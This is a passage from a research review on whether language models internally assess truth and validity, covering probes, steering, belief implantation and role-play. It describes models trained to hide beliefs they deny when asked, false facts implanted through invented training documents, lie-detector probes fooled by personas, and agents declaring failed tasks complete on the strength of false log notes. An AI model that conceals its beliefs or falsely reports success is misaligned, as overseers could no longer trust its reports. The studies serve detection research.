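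Some evidence suggests that models also process an argument's form separately from its content. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) traced how models complete syllogisms written with letters, such as "All A are B; all B are C; therefore all A are …". Some components suppress B, the term that appears in both premises, while others carry forward C, the term that belongs in the conclusion. The same mechanism operates with ordinary words, but the model's beliefs about those words interfere with it. However, a model could complete a valid argument without being able to judge whether an argument is valid.

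*The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) tracked hidden states from sentence to sentence through written deductions. The states grouped by topic and language, but the changes between them were similar for deductions with the same logical form, even across topics and languages. This shows that models represent the form of an argument, which they would need to do to assess its validity. It doesn't show that they assess validity, since invalid arguments also have a logical form.

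### Whether a step of reasoning is right

Models also produce arguments when they solve problems in writing, and probes can often predict whether the answer will be right. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.95 for mathematical solutions by a small Qwen model, although held-out AUCs for four other models ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. After only the first step of a solution, the probe scored 0.79, while a classifier using the text of that step scored 0.59. In three of four models, wrong solutions also got clearly higher error scores than right solutions to the same problem, so the probe wasn't detecting only which problems were hard.

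*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar signal in the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a result. The hidden states gave an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier of the text. A signal that appears before a mistake can't be an assessment of that mistake, and is more like a prediction that the answer will be wrong.

These probes are also trained on labels for whether the final answer was right, regardless of how well the reasoning supports it. A solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out counts as correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed the intermediate answers of models trained to reason at length. In one Llama-based model, probes trained on mathematics reached AUCs of 0.82 and 0.84 on the kind of problem they were trained on, but only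 0.56 and 0.63 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on the logic puzzles themselves reached only 0.67 on them.

Much of what the probes detect may also be detectable from the text alone. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model went back over its work. The probe's AUC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the text classifier. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding hidden states to a detector that already used information from the model's output raised its AUC by between 0.002 and 0.06.

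Judging single reasoning steps is closer to judging validity, since each step is a small inference. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) labelled the steps of Llama-3.1-8B's solutions as correct or incorrect. Ordinary probes scored between 0.53 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. A more successful method replaced the model's MLPs with more interpretable components, traced which components influenced each step, and classified the resulting network of influences. It reached AUCs of 0.76 for logical expressions, 0.92 for arithmetic and 0.70 for school mathematics problems. But errors left different patterns in each kind of task, which counts against a single internal signal that a step doesn't follow.

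Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, extracted more information from hidden states with a small neural network that reads every layer at every token. They trained it on mathematics and then tested it on planning and general-knowledge problems, where it detected wrong steps better on average than separate verifier models up to 810 times its size. However, such a network can do part of the checking itself. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks because of this concern.

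Finding where an argument fails is harder still. Subhnil and colleagues had a model restart its failed solutions from many points to find the step after which it could hardly ever recover. No single probe located that step better than a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through. They think their labels, based on only 4 to 16 attempts at each point, may have been too noisy to reveal a better probe. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) identifies the first error as a sudden departure from the usual path of hidden states. This method works across models and datasets when it has labels for the solution it is examining, but the version that needs no labels does not transfer reliably.

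### The search for soundness

A reader deciding whether to accept an argument's conclusion needs to know whether the argument is sound, meaning that it is valid and its premises are true. No study so far seems to have found a representation of soundness in language models. Bertolazzi and colleagues varied the truth of the conclusion but not of the premises, and one of their prompts used "logical soundness" to mean validity.

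A test would have to vary validity and the truth of the premises separately while keeping the conclusion the same. For example, all four of these arguments could end with "so all whales are animals":

| | True premises | False premise or premises |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All whales are mammals; all mammals are animals. | All whales are fish; all fish are animals. |
| Invalid | All whales are living things; all animals are living things. | All whales are plants; all animals are plants. |

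Only the argument at the top left is sound. A probe that picked it out would not be enough, because a linear probe can add two separate signals. If validity and true premises each contribute 1 point, the sound argument scores 2 and the others score 1, 1 and 0, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them perfectly. The model might never have combined the two properties. The better measure is whether true premises matter more when the argument is valid:

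interaction = (valid, true − valid, false) − (invalid, true − invalid, false)

Here each term is the average score of one kind of argument. If the score is just the sum of a validity signal and a signal for true premises, the result is (2 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 0. If the score is 1 for sound arguments and 0 for all others, the result is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. Researchers would need to find such a signal without training the probe on soundness, for instance by looking among the model's existing features, because a probe trained on soundness could combine validity and truth itself.

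Some behaviour suggests that models check whether premises are sufficient more readily than whether they are true. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a question asks for a total in dollars, but the problem gives no prices. When the question adds that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replies that nobody can determine the total. When it instead adds that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplies $3 by 14 and answers $42. This answer is reasonable, because the question introduces the price with "given that", which a reader can take as a request to suppose it. But models sometimes also wrote that the passage stated the invented premise.

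### A missing concept or a biased one

The content effect could mean that models have no concept of support and respond only to plausibility and familiar wording, or that they have such a concept but belief biases it, as it does in people.

Qwen2.5-32B's immediate answers depended on both the validity of the argument and the plausibility of its conclusion. When conclusions were implausible, it called 61 percent of the valid arguments valid, but only 2 percent of the invalid ones. When conclusions were plausible, the figures were 100 and 32.5 percent. Validity therefore raised the share of arguments it called valid by about 60 to 70 percentage points, and plausibility raised it by 30 to 40.

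However, a model can judge most types of syllogism correctly by following two crude rules. No valid conclusion follows from two negative premises, or from two premises that begin with "some". These rules identify 28 of the 37 types of premise pair that have no valid conclusion. A system that called every other type valid would classify 55 of the 64 types correctly, or 86 percent, without considering how the terms connect. Qwen3-14B was about as accurate when it answered immediately. Nobody has shown that models use these rules, but a validity direction learned from such answers could represent little more than the rules.

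Models give stronger evidence of having a concept of validity when they reason in writing. Several then classified more than 96 percent of the arguments correctly, with almost no content effect. People can also often correct a hasty judgement by working through the argument, and we don't conclude from the hasty judgement that they lack the concept. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found inconsistencies in the everyday reasoning of both people and models, and predicted people's answers using attention heads that respond to content rather than abstract structure. This complicates the comparison, because human reasoning may also owe less to abstract rules than we assume in making it.

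It can also be reasonable to judge an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable. If most arguments in ordinary text that lead to absurd conclusions contain a mistake, an absurd conclusion is a good reason to suspect one. This is an error only when the question is strictly about validity. To avoid this error, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on syllogisms, has a language model translate each argument into logical notation and a theorem prover decide whether it is valid.

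On balance, the evidence suggests that models can assess validity, but with bias, at least for deductive arguments and when they can write out their reasoning. Studies of syllogisms can't show whether a model also represents the support a reason gives to a conclusion it doesn't guarantee, as when wet mud on a butler's shoes supports a suspicion about him.

### Arguments that nobody asked about

In nearly all of these syllogism experiments, the prompt asked the model to judge the argument, but Habermas's claim applies whenever someone understands a reason, even if nobody asks them to assess it.

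*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on mathematical problems with contradictory premises or faulty partial solutions. GPT-4o pointed out the flaw in 11.0 percent of cases without being asked, and in 57.4 percent when the prompt told it to check. o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did so in 4.0 and 74.2 percent of cases. The models could evidently find many flaws that they didn't mention. They similarly overlooked impossible statistics when several sources disagreed.

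But a model can criticize more often without judging better. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a model given an ordinary prompt explicitly challenged none of the false assumptions in a set of questions. When told to look for them, it challenged 74 percent, but it also objected to 57 percent of the questions that had nothing wrong with them. Much of the increase therefore came from a greater readiness to object.

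In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of bad arguments more directly. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly and on which it had not accepted a false claim presented without an argument. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for that claim, repeating the original question after each one. A model that assessed the arguments should have kept its answer. The largest Llama 3.1 model did so 88 percent of the time against slippery-slope arguments, but only 29 percent against equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning partway through. Larger models in the Llama family resisted the arguments better. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

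The arguments also contained invented facts, so a model could have been persuaded because it accepted the premises as true, not because it failed to detect the fallacy. To separate these explanations, researchers could present the same invented facts in a valid argument, in a fallacious one, and as a plain list. If the fallacious argument persuaded models no more than the list did, and the valid one persuaded them more, the models would be responding to whether the premises support the conclusion.

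A probe could look for an assessment of validity that doesn't show up in a model's answers. Researchers could train the probe on arguments that the model had judged for validity, then apply it while the model did an unrelated task, such as checking the same arguments for spelling mistakes. Richter and colleagues ran a similar experiment on people, in which readers reacted to false sentences during a spelling task. If the probe still separated valid from invalid arguments, including unfamiliar forms that the crude rules get wrong, the model would be assessing arguments without being asked to.

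## Whether internal assessments affect what a model says and does

Suppose a probe found that a model assesses every argument it processes, even while checking the spelling. If the assessment made no difference to what the model said or did, it would hardly be the model's own position. Someone who thinks the ice on a lake is too thin to walk on stays off it, or at least hesitates. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls a signal like this epiphenomenal, meaning that a probe can read it but it has no causal connection to the output.

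### What steering shows about use

Early experiments changed models' answers by adding a truth direction to their hidden states, which shows that later layers respond to that direction. But the added signal may be much stronger than any that arises when a model processes text without intervention, so these experiments don't show how models normally arrive at their answers.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared the length of steering vectors with the median change that occurs naturally between the two states in question. In a Qwen model, the vectors were 77 times as long as that change and produced 54 percent of the effect of replacing the hidden states in all the remaining layers. In a Llama model, they were 26 times as long and produced 82 percent of the effect. Steering at the natural size had almost no effect.

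*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, with probability 1, no text would put the model into the steered state. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the states that texts can produce are scattered points in a continuous space, and almost any steering will miss all of them, even if only slightly. How far it misses matters more. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering in a straight line took the model far from its natural behaviour. Steering along a curve fitted to the natural states gave more natural outputs.

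Failed steering is also hard to interpret. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) first tested whether steering could change an answer at the point where the model gives it. The steering changed none of 400 answers, so the paper drew no conclusion about whether the model used the signal. Transplanting natural states did have an effect, which depended on the candidate answer those states represented. Jayabahu found that small pushes along a direction that tracked the truth perfectly never made a model answer a rival truthfully. But that model already deceived rivals every time, so the experiment could only have detected an increase in honesty.

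Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a tiny model on a puzzle that involves combining six numbers to reach a target. By the end of a solution, probes predicted with an AUC of about 0.94 whether the answer would be right. The researchers then steered the model along directions found by three methods. In their tests on attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 answers out of 256, and the settings that corrected 5 also made 3 or 4 correct answers wrong.

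This doesn't show that the model ignores the signal, because a signal that a solution is going well need not make the solution correct or contain the next step. A fairer test would push the signal towards "wrong" and see whether the model goes back and tries something else.

A probe may also read a mixture of information, only some of which the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively. They split a truth probe's direction into features, using a tool that breaks hidden states into these simpler components. Of the 100 features that best matched the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

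The researchers tested this on statements they had not used to rank the features. Removing features that were on both lists flipped 12.2 percent of the answers, removing the same number that only the probe relied on flipped 8.5 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The difference between the first two figures is modest, especially since the researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. But the model evidently uses some of the features the probe relies on much more than others.

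### Agents that rely on their records

The best example of an assessment with too little influence comes from agents, systems in which a model carries out tasks by operating software. An agent's actions sometimes fail without an error message, such as when a tap on a phone misses the Wi-Fi switch. The agent's log may then list the tap and mark the task as complete, even though the screen still shows that Wi-Fi is off.

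In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested how models decide in such cases. They used decision models, which agents consult for quick choices and which give each option a probability without writing out any reasoning. In phone tasks, the model read text descriptions of real screens from 245 apps and decided whether the task was complete. In a text-based household game, it decided whether to move on to the next step, and a failed action produced the message "Nothing happens." In a simulated online shop, it decided whether to buy a product, and after a failure the page showed the required options as unselected.

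The researchers wrote five versions of the situation for each of 1,235 decisions, varying whether the log listed the action, whether it included a note of success, and whether the screen or message showed that the action had worked. The table gives results for one model with 4 billion parameters. The first three rows show the average factor by which each change multiplied the probability of going ahead.

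| | Phones | Household game | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that the action worked | 1.05 | 3.3 | 1.02 |
| Listing the action in the log | 3.0 | 13 | 41 |
| Adding a false note of success | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.07 |
| Went ahead after a failure with a false note | 95% | 90% | 100% |

The researchers tested four models in all three settings, and in every case some part of the log influenced the model more than the evidence of what had happened did. When a failed action was falsely recorded as successful, the models went ahead 53 to 100 percent of the time. One larger model, tested only on phones, gave the screen slightly more weight than either part of the log, but still declared 65 percent of these failed tasks complete.

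Probes of the models' hidden states distinguished success from failure better than the probability that the models gave to "complete". The hardest comparison used only situations with a note reporting success. Half of these notes were true, so the presence of a note did not help to identify successes. On phones, the models' probability had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.61, while the probes reached 0.74 to 0.79 on apps left out of their training, an improvement of 0.16 to 0.24 depending on the model.

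The probes scored 1.00 in the game and the shop, but so did a classifier that used only the text, because failures there left obvious traces in it. On phones, a classifier that used only the screen's words scored 0.59 across all the situations, while the probes scored 0.77 to 0.80. The phone result is therefore better evidence that the models had computed something beyond the words on the screen. However, a probe trained on artificial phone screens scored only 0.63 on real ones, so it had not found a general signal for failure.

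To find where the log starts to outweigh the evidence of failure, the researchers transplanted hidden states between versions of the same situation. These states occurred naturally, so the experiment avoids the problem of an exaggerated push. For phones, a transplant at layer 24 of 32 transferred 60 percent of the screen's effect but only 25 percent of the note's. By layer 30, the figure for the note had risen to 62 percent. The evidence of failure therefore reached the point of decision first and had some influence there, but the log outweighed it in the last layers.

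The researchers built an outside program to use the neglected signal by blocking a decision to go ahead when the probe indicated failure. They tested it in working agents while making 30 percent of the relevant actions fail. The program raised the share of completed tasks from 42.5 to 61.2 percent in the game and from 8.5 to 13.5 percent in the shop. Blocking decisions at random gave completion rates of 58.2 percent in the game, where trying again was nearly always right, but only 4.5 percent in the shop.

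### The weight of evidence behind an estimate

An assessment based on reasons should also guide how far a model changes its mind when it gets new evidence. Suppose you have tossed one unfamiliar coin twice and got one head, and another 40 times and got 20. Your best estimate for each is that heads comes up half the time, but you should hold the second estimate more firmly. If you begin by treating every possible rate of heads as equally likely, then after k heads in n tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is

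p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

| Evidence so far | Estimate now | After one more head | After 16 more tosses with 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 tosses | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 20 heads in 40 tosses | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this kind of problem to measure the weight of an estimate, which is the number of new observations it is worth:

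weight = number of new tosses × (influence of old evidence / influence of new evidence)

For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the influences are 64/82 and 16/82, so the weight is 16 × 4, or 64. The result is the same whether the reasoner sees the 64 outcomes written out or only the totals.

Whether the tosses were written out or given as totals made a large difference to the nine open models tested, which had 8 to 397 billion parameters. The models treated 64 tosses as worth between 20 and 53 when they were written out, and between 9 and 151 when they were given as totals. With totals, the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. In six of the models, the researchers also compared cases where the two forms had produced nearly the same estimate. The same 16 new tosses then moved the estimates by clearly different amounts in five of the six. The estimates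 moved more after totals in four of those models and more after written-out tosses in one.

Li and colleagues propose that the models do not store a count of the evidence behind an estimate, but recompute its weight from the text each time. Steering results from two models with 8 billion parameters fit this explanation. Steering once changed the estimate as much as real tosses would have. After 16 new tosses, at most 12 percent of the steered change remained in one model and 24 percent in the other, compared with 42 and 43 percent of a change from real tosses. An irrelevant passage of the same length did not undo the steered change, so the reversal came from the new evidence. A third model retained a steered change at least as well as one from real tosses, so researchers have to run this check on each model.

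When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the totals, and 64 tosses were then worth between 58 and 67 in either form. Two recent commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also came close to 64, although Opus always reasons before it answers. Models can therefore weigh evidence properly, at least with coin tosses, but they mostly don't without written reasoning. People are also unreliable at weighing evidence. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that people's confidence depends more on how strongly the evidence points one way than on how much of it there is.

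### How deeply a model holds a fact

A belief should also show up in reasoning about other subjects and survive a challenge. In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested for both by giving 24 false facts to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tried three methods: stating the false fact in the prompt, editing the parameters that store the original fact, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the false fact for granted.

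They gave the model tasks that depended indirectly on the false fact, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether it used the fact. To test whether the model would stick to the fact when challenged, they told it that its training had included something false and asked what it really believed, or had another model argue against the fact over four turns. They also used truth probes to check whether the model's hidden states for the false fact resembled those for known truths.

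Editing the model's parameters mostly failed. Prompting and training on documents both led the model to use all but the most absurd facts in its work. When challenged, the model often abandoned facts it had been given in a prompt, but it kept most of those it had learned from documents, except the absurd ones. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

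The probes did not distinguish prompting from training. After either method, they classified most of the false facts as true and the real facts as false. A model can therefore carry an internal signal that a claim is true and still abandon the claim as soon as someone objects.

Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to detect implanted falsehoods. The probes detected most of them but missed the most plausible of those implanted by training on invented documents. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim. One of the probes relied partly on how normal the text seemed, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

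In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a Qwen model to treat any text between two markers in its prompt as established fact. They then translated its hidden states into words. When the original model processed a false fact between the markers, words such as "false" and "wrong" often appeared in the translations. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. Yet the trained model backed down more readily when challenged than models trained on documents about a single fact did, so the absence of an internal objection to a claim does not mean that a model will hold to it under challenge.

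To test whether a method can read a model's beliefs, researchers need models whose beliefs they already know. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to repeat a claim may believe it, disbelieve it or merely have a verbal habit. They therefore trained models to hold a hidden belief, such as that the user is a woman. The models stated the belief in their written reasoning but denied it when asked. To check that the belief was more than a habit of reasoning, the researchers gave the models unrelated tasks. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, for example, a model would use the feminine form of the verb, although nobody had mentioned gender.

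Readings based on hidden states or answer probabilities had been right more than 80 percent of the time about models instructed to misreport their beliefs. With the trained models, they were right only 50 to 65 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such readings can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes. They also acknowledge a circularity in the test, since researchers can verify a belief only if they can already detect it in some other way. The test therefore leaves out beliefs that can't be detected otherwise.

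### When an assessment lies idle

A traveller packing from a list ticks off "passport" and leaves, although the passport is lying in plain view on the table. If someone at the door asks, "Have you got your passport?", she looks and goes back for it. Her mistake doesn't show that she is unable to judge whether she has packed it, because one question is enough to make her use that ability.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked their models whether the last action had worked. The table shows how well the 4-billion-parameter model distinguished failures from successes when asked. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

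| | Its original decision score | Its answer when asked | Program using the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Household game | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Online shop | 0.56 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The model in the household game resembles the traveller. So do the models that accepted fabricated statistics in a group discussion, since most of them found the clearest error when they reviewed the message alone. In the shop, the question didn't help. The text there reveals the answer, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the text, and there is little reason to say the model had judged anything. The phones are a harder case, because the hidden states contained more information than the words on the screen revealed, but the question elicited almost none of it. However, these models had to answer at once, and writing out their reasoning might have helped them, as it did with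 the coins.

An internal assessment tends to guide a model when the task calls for it or when the model writes it down before answering. It tends to have no effect when something else in the text, such as a log entry or a confident analyst, already gives an answer. A model, like a person, may still hold a stance if its assessment has no effect on one occasion, but not if no question or task can make the assessment affect what it says or does.

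The model did not carry a correction over from one kind of task to another, though a person probably would. After the researchers trained it on phone examples until it relied on the screen, the share of failed tasks in new apps that it declared complete despite a false note fell from 91 to 47 percent. In the shop, it still bought the wrong product every time. A traveller who had missed a flight because she trusted her list would probably check more than her passport the next time, because she would know why trusting the list had been a mistake.

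## Whether the assessment is the model's own or belongs to the context and the role

A ghostwriter who drafts a speech for a senator checks every sentence against the senator's beliefs, though she may disagree with all of them. A language model's internal assessment of what is true could likewise guide its output while belonging to an author or character in the text rather than to the model. Tracking what a speaker believes can help a model predict what that speaker will say.

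Good evidence should change a model's truth signal, so a change alone doesn't show that the model has adopted somebody's outlook. A model that stops treating a shop as open because the user attached a closure notice has learned something, whereas one that does so only because the user sounds sure has just gone along with the user. *FIGS* (2026) shows that a simple count of changes can easily confuse the two. In 55 conversations, the user gave valid new evidence and the model should have revised its position. A measure of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, recorded a change of side in 25 of them. By the study's own grading, the model handled 14 of those 25 conversations correctly and failed to do so in 9 of the 30 without a change.

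### Whose opinion a probe finds

The label-free method of Burns and colleagues looks for a direction that gives opposite readings for a statement and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of a question can meet this requirement perfectly. For example, a probe could assign 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question contains the letter z, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities then sum to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both of the method's penalties are zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it.

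To see what training does find, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The researchers acknowledge that the direction may have tracked only whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the proposed answer, rather than her beliefs.

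Another experiment avoided that problem by leaving her opinion unstated. Alice identified the topics of short texts correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. The model then processed a new text about a company. Almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method gave the answer Alice would have given, although they classified other topics well. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Two other label-free methods mostly gave the correct topic, so both the correct answer and Alice's answer could be read from the same hidden states.

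Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and many of those outlooks are roughly as consistent as the truth.

### Taking a text at its word

A model can also treat a premise as true just because the text asserts it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a premise changes the truth signal for a later statement, called the hypothesis. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" supports "The children are wet." The prompt called the premise either correct or incorrect, and a probe gave the hypothesis a probability of being true. For a premise that supports the hypothesis, their two main scores are

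effect = probability after "correct" − probability with no premise

face-value error = (probability after "incorrect" − probability with no premise) / effect, or 0 if this is negative

own-view error = difference between the probabilities after "correct" and "incorrect" / effect

Suppose the hypothesis gets 0.5 with no premise and 0.9 after a premise labelled "correct". If the label changes to "incorrect", a model that accepts the label should give 0.5 or less, so its face-value error is 0 and its own-view error is at least 1. A model that relies on its own view of the premise should ignore the label and stay at 0.9, so its face-value error is 1 and its own-view error is 0.

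In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, probes trained on science questions with premises had face-value errors of only 0.04 to 0.08 and own-view errors of about 1.2. The signal therefore followed what the text asserted, even though the premises were general facts that the model might have known. Most probes showed the opposite pattern for descriptions of pictures, probably because the model responded to the words of the premise and ignored the label. It never saw the pictures, so it had no view of its own about them. Schouten and colleagues also found that the later layers of an instruction-tuned model took assertions at face value more than those of the untuned version.

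For probes trained without premises, an unrelated premise, or one made of random characters, often shifted the reading about as much as a relevant one did. Training the probes with premises reduced this shift to between 0.4 and 0.8 of the relevant premise's effect. Random characters contain no evidence and express no viewpoint, so some of the shift was neither learning nor agreement, and small shifts along a truth direction may be meaningless.

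The direction can also turn when the context changes, which makes a fixed probe less reliable. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared the direction from false to true with and without background text in four models. The two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and grew more similar in the middle ones, but never coincided. The direction turned further when the background text contradicted what the model had learned than when it agreed. However, they measured the directions just before the models wrote a supporting or opposing reply, as instructed, so part of the turn may come from preparing that reply.

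### Signals that invert during a conversation

The largest changes appear in Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, yes-or-no questions and read the hidden state at the answer, once with "Yes" and once with "No". A probe trained on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, scored how factual each answer was. They summarised the scores as a margin:

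margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the other answer)

If "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If "No" later scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means the probe still separates the answers but ranks them backwards.

They first told the model that it was opposite day and to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. Within a few turns the margin was negative, and the model's accuracy had fallen from 99 to 11.8 percent. A direction for ethics, learned from questions about right and wrong, also inverted. Both directions may have tracked only the answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers retrained the factuality probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day questions, always labelled by the facts. They used this stricter probe in the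 rest of their main experiments, but the ethics result has no such control.

They then tested two long conversations. One, from an earlier publication, was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and ended up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation. The researchers replayed them as if it had taken part. By the end, the stricter probe ranked the answers about each conversation's topic backwards, while its margin for general questions was roughly unchanged. The accuracy of the model's answers followed a similar pattern:

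| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The signal inverted in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation about consciousness. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the signal shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Accumulating evidence is a poor explanation for this, because each side's arguments stayed in the context while the other side replied.

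Fiction changed the signal much less than the conversations did. The signal hardly changed when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's turn contained one about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more when the story was about a conscious language model named Gemma. So the claims alone were not enough to invert the signal.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar inversions, but the 4-billion one changed little. Steering the 27-billion model along one direction made it say "yes" more often to questions about chakras, but less often after the chakra conversation. The effect on questions about consciousness stayed the same. Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as the model playing a role, not as a change in its knowledge or beliefs.

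### Speaking as Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues found almost the reverse. The models spoke in character, but their truth signals hardly changed. The study used fifteen personas, ten historical figures such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie and five general types such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 on similar topics that the person would have known to be false. All of these statements are false today, so the two sets differ only in whether the persona would have believed them.

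They gave models a persona in four ways. They described the character in a prompt, gave the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the person, or trained it on 300 answers written in character. The fourth and most thorough method, character training, taught the model from a written account of the character's worldview and then from its own self-descriptions in that role. For comparison, they trained models on bad medical advice. Such training can produce emergent misalignment, in which a model also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

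The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

| Training | Rise in truth signal | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. The rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them, while the behavioural figures in that row cover a wider range. Still, a separate comparison with equal amounts of training also found larger changes from the harmful training than from character training.

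To test whether a model would defend a claim, the researchers had it assert the claim and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models trained on in-character answers defended 64.9 percent of the statements that were true both in the persona's time and now, but only 14.2 percent of the persona's mistakes. They often withdrew a mistake while still speaking as the character. A model playing Darwin could withdraw the claim that the aether exists and stay in character, so something other than Darwin's outlook was influencing what it said.

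The personas did affect the signal somewhat. Every method lowered the probe's readings less for the persona's mistakes than for the matched falsehoods. The readings also helped predict behaviour. Models defended about 7 percent of the claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27 percent of those one standard deviation above. After character training, Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play selects a character the model can already play, while deeper training starts to change what the model treats as true.

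### Probes that follow the role

A probe's training examples also affect whether it follows a character's beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, including some given in the role of a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They compared each character's claims with the model's "default belief", which is what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

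Most of the eight earlier probes the researchers tested separated true answers from false ones well in Llama 3.3 70B, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer came from the ordinary assistant and every false one from a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role. They therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt. The AUC of a probe based on the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it tended to rate the flat-earther's falsehoods as more honest than the truth. The AUCs of two other probes barely changed.

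Another test compared correct answers that broke a formatting instruction with wrong answers that followed it. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes scored the wrong answers higher. The one exception had ranked falsehoods above truths in the first persona test.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, including questions the model was told to answer falsely. Its AUC was 0.976 when both answers followed the same persona prompt, and at least 0.90 in all three models. It also followed the facts when the prompt described a character, Nora, who privately believed that 7 × 6 = 13. Models therefore keep a readable signal for the facts while they play characters who deny them, though the probe doesn't show that they use it.

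### Why the results seem to disagree

The two main studies differ in several ways that could explain why the signal inverted in one and hardly moved in the other.

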